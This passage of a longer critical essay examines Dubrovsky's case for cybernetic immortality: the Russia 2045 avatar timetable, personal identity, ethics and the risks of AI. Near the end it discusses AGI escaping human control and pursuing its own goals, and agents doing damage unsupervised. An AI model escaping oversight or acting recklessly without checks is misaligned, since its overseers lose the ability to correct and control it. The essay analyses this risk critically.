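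In 2012 he also saw grounds to hope that within 10 to 15 years, or by 2027 at the latest, there would be a breakthrough in understanding how the brain produces subjective reality. One year of that period remains, and no explanation is generally accepted. Lektorsky, a philosopher at Dubrovsky's institute, writes in *Humanism versus Transhumanism* (2025) that science still has a very poor idea of what consciousness is, what it does and why it evolved. He calls transferring it a fantasy for now.

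### The avatar timetable

Russia 2045's promises were much more specific than Dubrovsky's. Danaylov (2012), in *2045*, reproduced the timetable the movement published in June 2012. The table compares this timetable with the situation at the end of 2026.

| Stage | Promised date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar A: a robot body controlled by thought | 2015–2020, "as popular as a car"; sensations from all five senses by 2025 | Trial participants control computers and speech software |
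| Avatar B: a human brain living in an artificial body | 2020–2025 | Nobody has transplanted a human brain |
| Avatar C: a personality on a non-biological carrier | First success in 2035 | Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals |
| Avatar D: a body of nanorobots or a hologram | 2040–2050 | Not yet due |

The movement's most accurate prediction was about thought control, although it expected a consumer product and the actual users are a small number of patients. Its prediction about sensation was much less accurate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, notes that speech implants still work in one direction and send no feedback to the brain. Other devices do stimulate the brain, but none comes close to transmitting all five senses.

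Reports differed on the dates even at the time. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) also gave 2035 for uploading a mind, while UPI (2013) gave a period from 2030 to 2045. UPI added that versions of Avatars A, B and C already existed, citing results such as a chip that took over the function of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Replacing one function in a rat is far from transferring a personality. When Itskov defended the project in 2017, he blamed its poor reception mainly on cultural stereotypes and reported no technical results. Dubrovsky had criticised Bolonkin's date of 2020 as too optimistic, but his own movement's timetable was too optimistic as well.

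### Would it be the same person?

Lektorsky argues that even if the technology worked, the person who woke up would be someone else. People's sense of who they are depends on their memories, and in those memories they have a body. After the transfer that body would be gone, so they would have to regard themselves as a different person, and the transfer would not have saved anyone from death.

As it stands, the argument is too broad. People who lose their limbs or become paralysed also remember a body they no longer have, and they do not usually conclude that they are someone else. Adults remember having a child's body. Lektorsky could reply that a living body continues throughout in these cases, but then the continuous body makes them the same person, and the memories matter less to the argument.

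Dubrovsky's own principles raise a harder problem. If the same information can exist in many carriers, engineers could make two copies of one person. Both would remember the same life, but as two separate people they could not both be the original. Having the same information as a person is therefore not enough to be that person. Present mapping methods make the problem worse because they require a dead brain. Dubrovsky's preference for gradual change through partly biological systems may help, since there would be no moment when one being stops and another starts, but he doesn't work this out. He places the "reincarnation of personality" among the difficult questions that people will face after the technology succeeds, but anyone deciding whether to undergo the procedure would want the answer beforehand.

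Dolinina doubts that there is anything to transfer. Following the psychologist James Gibson, she argues that experience happens to a living creature in surroundings that offer it things to use or avoid. A mind without a living body would have no such surroundings. Its avatar would be like a radio telescope, giving access to a reality that its user has no natural reason to trust. She also asks when a body whose organs are replaced one by one stops being human.

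The fly experiment supports half of Dolinina's case. The same leg commands were almost useless without feedback from the senses, so behaviour does depend on a body in an environment, but a simulated body was enough. To exclude avatars, she would have to show that the body must be alive, perhaps because things can only matter to a creature that can die. Dubrovsky thinks that simply replacing organs one by one could not produce an artificial body, since the whole has to organise itself.

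Voronin (2015) argues in *Time and Eternity in the Project "Russia 2045"* that the obstacle is social, because people acquire their personal qualities by growing up in a culture, largely through spontaneous processes that no institution controls. In his view, nobody can locate these qualities, model them on a computer and transplant them, so the avatar would become immortal but the person would not. He adds that neurophysiology studies thinking but not consciousness. The journal's editors note that the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin disagrees.

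Voronin's view resembles Ilyenkov's, and Dubrovsky can answer it in a similar way. The origin of a quality doesn't determine where it is now. Children learn language from other people, but a stroke can later take it away, so by then it depends on the brain. An accurate copy of the brain would therefore include what society had put there, at the biographical level of the ego-system. The objection has more force against minds built without copying a brain, because someone would have to provide their upbringing.

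### Would the greed be copied too?

Dubrovsky wants to move people out of their bodies because human nature makes them greedy, aggressive and selfish. But by his own account the ego-system has a genetic level and draws on the brain's centres of motivation, so an accurate copy of it would reproduce those inherited traits as well.

Dubrovsky argues that basic needs come from the body. He calls human beings the obedient servants, if not the slaves, of their bodies, and expects a mind free of pain, illness, fatigue and ageing to have higher aims. This is plausible for hunger and physical comfort, but much less so for the desire for status or power, which can continue long after physical needs are met. The Romans Pliny complained about, for example, accumulated property for reasons other than hunger. A digital person who still wanted status or power could seek more processors, copies of itself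 or influence over others.

Engineers could remove those desires during the transfer, but they would need to know which parts of the ego-system produce greed and what else those parts do. Dubrovsky rejected the genetic route because of the same kind of problem. The more the engineers changed, the weaker the claim that the original person had survived. This might not matter for saving civilisation, since less greedy successors would be enough, but people who volunteered in order to live forever would not get what they wanted.

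### The mid-century deadline

Dubrovsky expects collapse or renewal around the middle of the century, but he also writes that a "long and extremely complex" transformation of civilisation will begin only after the technology succeeds. These statements are hard to reconcile, because even on the movement's schedule the first transfer comes in 2035, which leaves about 15 years to change how more than eight billion people live.

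*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, considers a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years and a working digital twin of the human brain feasible in about twenty, or around 2046. Such a twin would be a scientific model, not a transferred person. AI could speed up the work, as it already has with the tracing of neurons, but the first successful transfers would still involve very few people and have no visible effect on world consumption.

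Dubrovsky can argue that the change does not have to wait for the last step. He expects each intermediate stage, such as artificial bodies and working models of the mind, to alter people's consciousness, and he thinks a great common goal would itself draw them away from consumerism. The first claim can be tested, because some people have lived with implants for years. The man in the study by Card and colleagues used his to talk to his family and friends and to keep his job.

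## Ethical arguments over remaking humans and the risks of the technologies

### Death and the meaning of life

Moving people out of their biological bodies might be a mistake even if engineers could do it. Opponents of cybernetic immortality often argue that a life without death would have no meaning, and Dubrovsky accepted part of this in 2013. He wrote that death has a deep function in biological evolution but none in cybernetic evolution, and that many of the meanings people now live by would disappear along with death. He asked readers to consider how lofty the aims that fill most of their lives really are. He expected more humane ones to replace them, but thought people cannot yet imagine these because they judge the future by purposes that come from their biology.

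The point about evolution does not answer the objection, because what something does for a species differs from what it means to a person. Sex evolved for reproduction, yet couples who use contraception do not find it pointless. Death could likewise lose its evolutionary function and still give shape to a life. The promise of unimaginable new meanings does not answer the objection either, because one could use it to defend any future equally well.

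Lektorsky, who also doubts that the transferred person would be the same person, argues that immortals would lose the values that make people human. They would need no children to succeed them and would have no frail old people to look after. Courage and self-sacrifice would make no sense without the possibility of death. Nobody would need compassion, since no harm could come to an immortal, and superintelligent machines would run everything, leaving people with no responsibility.

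Much of this rests on the assumption that immortals would be indestructible. The digital people Dubrovsky describes would not age, but they could still be destroyed in a fire or betrayed by a friend, so they would have occasions for courage and compassion. Losing some of these occasions might not matter, since nobody regrets the eradication of smallpox even though the disease gave nurses many chances to be brave and kind.

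Lektorsky's point about children is stronger. If nobody dies, people can keep having children only if the population keeps growing. Gubanov and Cheremnykh (2024), in *Transhumanism on a possibility of real immortality*, answer that people would settle other worlds, as Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky expected. But at only 1% growth a year, eight billion people would become eight trillion in about 700 years. Unless settlement kept up with that growth indefinitely, most immortals would never raise a child.

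The philosopher Ilya Demin replies to several such critics in *"Cyber Immortality" and the Transformation of Human Nature* (2014). One of them, S. N. Korsakov, argued in 2012 that every complex individual being must eventually fall apart, and that death gives a human life its value and makes it complete. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, Demin distinguishes mortality, which is a fact about the body, from finitude, which belongs to human existence itself because people always live within limits and are always trying to get past them. An immortal person would still be finite in this sense, knowing only some things, for example, and being unable to go back and choose differently. Demin also denies that death completes a life, since people can finish what they set out to do long before they die, or die with it undone.

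This argument answers Korsakov better than it answers Lektorsky, who had also written that immortals would lose the incentive to create. Death may be only one limit among many, but it sets a deadline, and someone who could learn the violin a century from now has less reason to start today. How much this matters is a psychological question. Demin says only that the opposite claim, that death robs life of meaning, is equally plausible.

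Gubanov and Cheremnykh point out that nobody has lived long enough to supply good evidence. They discuss the biologist Ilya Mechnikov's hypothesis that people who had lived a full life, of 90 to 140 years, would come to want death as a tired worker wants sleep. Mechnikov believed he had seen this in Leo Tolstoy, who wrote in his diary that death had become "almost desirable". But Tolstoy wrote this after a painful illness, and Gubanov and Cheremnykh suggest that such a wish comes from exhaustion, which people who did not age would not feel.

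They also cite Tolstoy and Fyodor Dostoevsky to support the claim that an endless life can have meaning, and see no difference in principle here between religious and technological immortality. But for Dostoevsky there was a difference, because he tied the meaning of life to faith in God as well as to immortality. Tolstoy's view fits their argument better, since he thought the meaning of life lay in coming closer to perfection, which a person could go on doing in any kind of body.

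### Which values would survive

Dubrovsky expects neo-humanity to keep today's highest values, such as love and justice, and to "cleanse" them of their dependence on biology. Gubanov and Cheremnykh defend this position, which they call moderate transhumanism, in *Our Future: Neohuman or Posthuman?* (2023). They define a person's essence as their mental and social life, and a person's nature as that essence together with the material that carries it. A person whose carrier is changed becomes a neo-human and is still human, while changing the essence produces a posthuman, which they say is the goal of radical transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom. In their view, only the radical programme conflicts with humanism. They also doubt that anyone would want to live as a program without a body, since kinship, cooking, sport and dance would have no place in such a life.

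Demin draws a similar line but defines the human essence as the ability to go beyond given conditions. On that definition, a ruthless being would count as human if it kept overcoming its limits. Gubanov and Cheremnykh include emotions and motives in the essence, which is closer to ordinary usage. But Dubrovsky's whole purpose is to change people's motives, so they need to say how far motives can change before the essence does. They allow some change, as when a child grows up, but give no way of finding the limit.

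Dubrovsky traces altruism to evolution, and in 2022 he wrote that fundamental values such as love, family and children have a biological basis. If leaving the body removes greed, it might also remove love, and he gives no reason why the transfer would remove only greed.

*Technotronic Man* (2026), by Ableev and Kuzminskaya, uses Russian cosmism, the tradition Dubrovsky draws on, to criticise transhumanism in general. They read Fedorov as treating victory over death as a moral task for a whole person, and object that the technical route eliminates the person whom progress was meant to serve. They also complain that people invest money and hope in improving machines because improving people looks less profitable. This complaint is close to Dubrovsky's fundamental asymmetry, but here it is an argument against his transhumanist solution.

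Lektorsky asks what would count as an improvement. Doctors have a rough norm of health, but nobody has a comparable norm for a better human being, and thinking faster is not the same as thinking well. Dubrovsky can answer that less greed and aggression would clearly be better. The third trait he considers harmful, "excessive" self-will, is harder to judge, because self-will also helps people resist those who want to control them.

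### Consent, access and power

Someone would have to decide how much self-will is excessive. In 2013, Dubrovsky called for a "powerful social subject", an organised force with state support and enough faith and will to concentrate intellectual, financial and technological resources. He expected it to grow around individuals convinced of their great mission. He admitted that such movements have often died out or led to unintended results, but he saw no other way to rebuild society.

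Dubrovsky sets no limits on this body's power and gives no procedure for stopping it if it goes wrong. By his own theory it would need both, because its leaders would have the same human nature as everyone else. He also argues that self-deception increases when a society faces problems that seem insoluble, and that people become very inventive in justifying their actions. A movement that believed it alone could save civilisation would be especially prone to such self-deception.

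Lektorsky warns that transhumanists present a project as if it were a forecast. People who believe the forecast act on it and make it come true, which the philosopher Karl Popper called the "Oedipus effect". Dubrovsky is more open, since he says the future is not fixed and asks people to have faith in it. But he also tells them the alternative is ruin, which makes the project hard to refuse.

Russia 2045 promised in its manifesto, which Gubanov and Cheremnykh quote, that people would decide for themselves whether to continue in a new body once the old one had worn out. This respects individual choice but fits badly with the aim of saving civilisation, because the people most attached to consumption could refuse and go on consuming. Dubrovsky does not explain what should happen if too few people volunteer.

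People would also need to be able to end a digital existence. In *The Illusion of Digital Immortality*, Razinov (2025) asks whether such an existence would be sovereign and include the freedom to die. If it did, endless boredom would be much less of a worry. But whoever owned the hardware might prevent digital people from switching themselves off, or restore them from a copy.

Dubrovsky says almost nothing about unequal access. Gubanov and Cheremnykh discuss it in *An Analysis of Certain Critical Assessments of Transhumanism* (2025) and concede that the rich would benefit first. They expect prices to fall, as prices for new medical treatments usually do, and propose redistribution through taxes and coverage by compulsory health insurance. These measures are reasonable for most technologies, but people who had to wait 20 years to afford immortality could die before the price fell.

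If repairing and improving people becomes profitable, Voronin expects the business to be run by merchants as irresponsible as the owners of the mass media, who supply children with violent games because they sell. He wants institutions with clearly defined functions to block the profit motive. He also wants expert review by humanities scholars to be a permanent part of strategic decisions about human evolution.

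### Safeguards for the converging technologies

Dubrovsky wants the social sciences and humanities to lead NBICS convergence. They would solve its ethical and legal problems, forecast its effects, authorise or refuse innovations, and counter threats. He does not say who would appoint the experts or what would happen if a government overruled them. The second question matters because he also wants the state to support the project.

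Dubrovsky's main fear about genome editing, an uncontrolled chain of mutations, is partly justified. Editing can miss its target or cause unintended changes, and people edited as embryos can pass those changes to their children. But an inherited change spreads only as fast as its carriers have children, which in humans leaves decades to notice a problem.

His defenders are less afraid of this route than he is. Gubanov and Cheremnykh consider two outcomes most likely: a genetically modified person with technical implants, and a human brain in an artificial body. They are not sure that isofunctionalism covers mental functions, which might need proteins and nucleic acids. In their 2025 paper, they accept reasonable risks but support bans, possibly temporary ones, on especially dangerous experiments. Their example is Russia's temporary ban on human cloning, which parliament passed in 2002 and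 extended in 2010. Such a ban is more definite than anything Dubrovsky proposes, and later generations can lift it if they learn more.

Reviewers would also need a standard to judge by. Dubrovsky offered part of one in 2023, arguing that a benefit to an institution can differ from a benefit to the person. His example is digital technology in schools. Officials report that it has improved the education system, but many pupils, parents and teachers strongly dislike how schools use it. He blames much of this gap on bureaucracy and concludes that the person should ultimately be the main subject of evaluation.

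This test is useful, and Dubrovsky's own programme should have to pass it. A transfer that helped civilisation survive could still be bad for the people who underwent it. Dubrovsky does not always apply the test, since the same paper puts the country as a whole, including its defence and information security, first among the subjects whose interests deserve study.

### The "fetish" of artificial intelligence

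Dubrovsky, Efimov and colleagues criticise the way people talk about AI in *The Fetish of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They agree that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can take over part of human thinking. But they object to treating it as a subject that acts and decides, because this lets the person who used it escape responsibility. They argue that courts leave the verdict to people because a lie detector will always make some mistakes. They prefer to call AI a "pseudo-subject" that has simplified versions of purpose, reflection, communication and social behaviour, and that human subjects control.

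Dubrovsky and colleagues blame the fetish on the owners of Western technology companies and their "hired theorists". Their main target is Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's DeepMind, who applied John Rawls's theory of justice to AI. They accuse him of making technology "come alive" because he writes that algorithms increasingly mediate "background justice". They take this term to mean something like mass justice, but in Rawls it means the fairness of the institutions within which people make their own agreements. Gabriel's principles are requirements for the people who design and use AI, so he does not remove human responsibility. The suspicion about employers could also apply to the critics, since one of them, Efimov, directed research at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI.

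They propose restricting people who misuse AI before restricting the technology. They say facial recognition is harmful only when someone uses it unlawfully. Yet they also say that the Russian authorities can do little against telephone and online fraud but fight political opponents quite effectively, partly with AI. A government that misuses AI is unlikely to punish itself, so a ban on certain systems may protect people better. Dubrovsky's earlier plan to let experts reject innovations would have allowed such a ban.

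### Artificial general intelligence

Restricting users works only while they control the machine. In his other 2022 paper, on AI and the global crisis, Dubrovsky warns that AGI could easily escape human control, generate its own goals and compete with people. Following Bostrom, he adds that it could overtake them without being conscious. He thinks isofunctionalism makes this conceivable, but finds it equally conceivable that nobody will manage to build such a system.

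The possibility of an unconscious AGI also complicates Dubrovsky's case for immortality. If a machine can match human intelligence without subjective reality, intelligent behaviour after a transfer would not show that anyone was having experiences. He would reply that engineers must reproduce the ego-system as well as the behaviour, but relatives talking to an avatar could not tell from the conversation whether the engineers had succeeded.

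Dubrovsky described the AI of his time as narrow, unable to teach itself in new conditions and dependent on a human operator. That description is out of date, because AI agents now work through long programming tasks, testing and correcting their own code, while a person only sets the goal and checks the result.

This makes Dubrovsky's warning about control more pressing, because an agent that works unsupervised for hours can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. It could do so by carrying out an assigned task recklessly, even if it had no goals of its own.

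Lektorsky was more confident in 2025 that machines could not replace human thought. He argued that AI finds correlations in existing examples and recombines them, but cannot discover causes or create anything really new. If people in the 17th century had been able to predict the planets' movements from big data, he argued, nobody would have needed classical mechanics. Similarly, text-generating AI would have left literature with variations on Shakespeare.

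The claim about recombination already had a counterexample when he wrote. In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games to copy. It beat the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Winning at Go is a much narrower achievement than writing a great play, but AI systems have since found new results in mathematics too.

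Games and mathematics do not test Lektorsky's claim about causes. A system that only analyses records will struggle to separate causes from correlations, but so would a scientist who could not run experiments.

Dubrovsky thinks AI could be dangerous without being a higher form of intelligence, and recalls that barbarians destroyed the more developed civilisation of antiquity. He therefore wants developers to build ethical limits into AI. Dubrovsky and colleagues doubt that this can work in general. They argue that ethical norms do not form a clear hierarchy and that the right choice nearly always depends on the circumstances, so programmers can model ethics only in special cases.

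### Is the digital path easier to control?

The AGI warning weakens Dubrovsky's first reason for preferring the non-biological route, that digital models and brain emulations give "comparatively controllable" results. He could answer that researchers can pause and inspect a brain model, and that an emulated person would have human attachments that an AGI might lack.

The first answer holds for early experiments. But a finished neo-human would organise itself and pursue its own goals, the same features that make AGI hard to control. It would also be a person, so permanent control would deny it the freedom Dubrovsky promises. The second answer applies only to copies of real people. His alternative method, which models thinking without copying a brain, is hard to distinguish from AGI research and carries the same risk.

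Despite the danger, Dubrovsky urges Russia to concentrate its efforts on AGI and overtake its competitors. He and his co-authors call some of these countries "strategic opponents" and list military uses among the benefits. A country that stays out of the race risks depending on whoever wins it. But a race leaves less time for the forecasting and authorisation he wanted in 2013, and if an AGI did escape control, the danger would be much the same whichever country had built it. In 2013 he also wanted the United Nations to organise the response to the global crisis, but he suggests no similar role for it in limiting AGI.

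Dubrovsky puts more hope in hybrid intelligence, which combines human and artificial abilities and which he says already exists to some degree. A hybrid system keeps a human involved, but a person who works much more slowly than the machine may end up merely approving its decisions. Dubrovsky and colleagues want to join human and machine while preserving the human partner's basic qualities. If those qualities include the greed and aggression that Dubrovsky blames for the crisis, a hybrid would give people more powerful means of acting on them.
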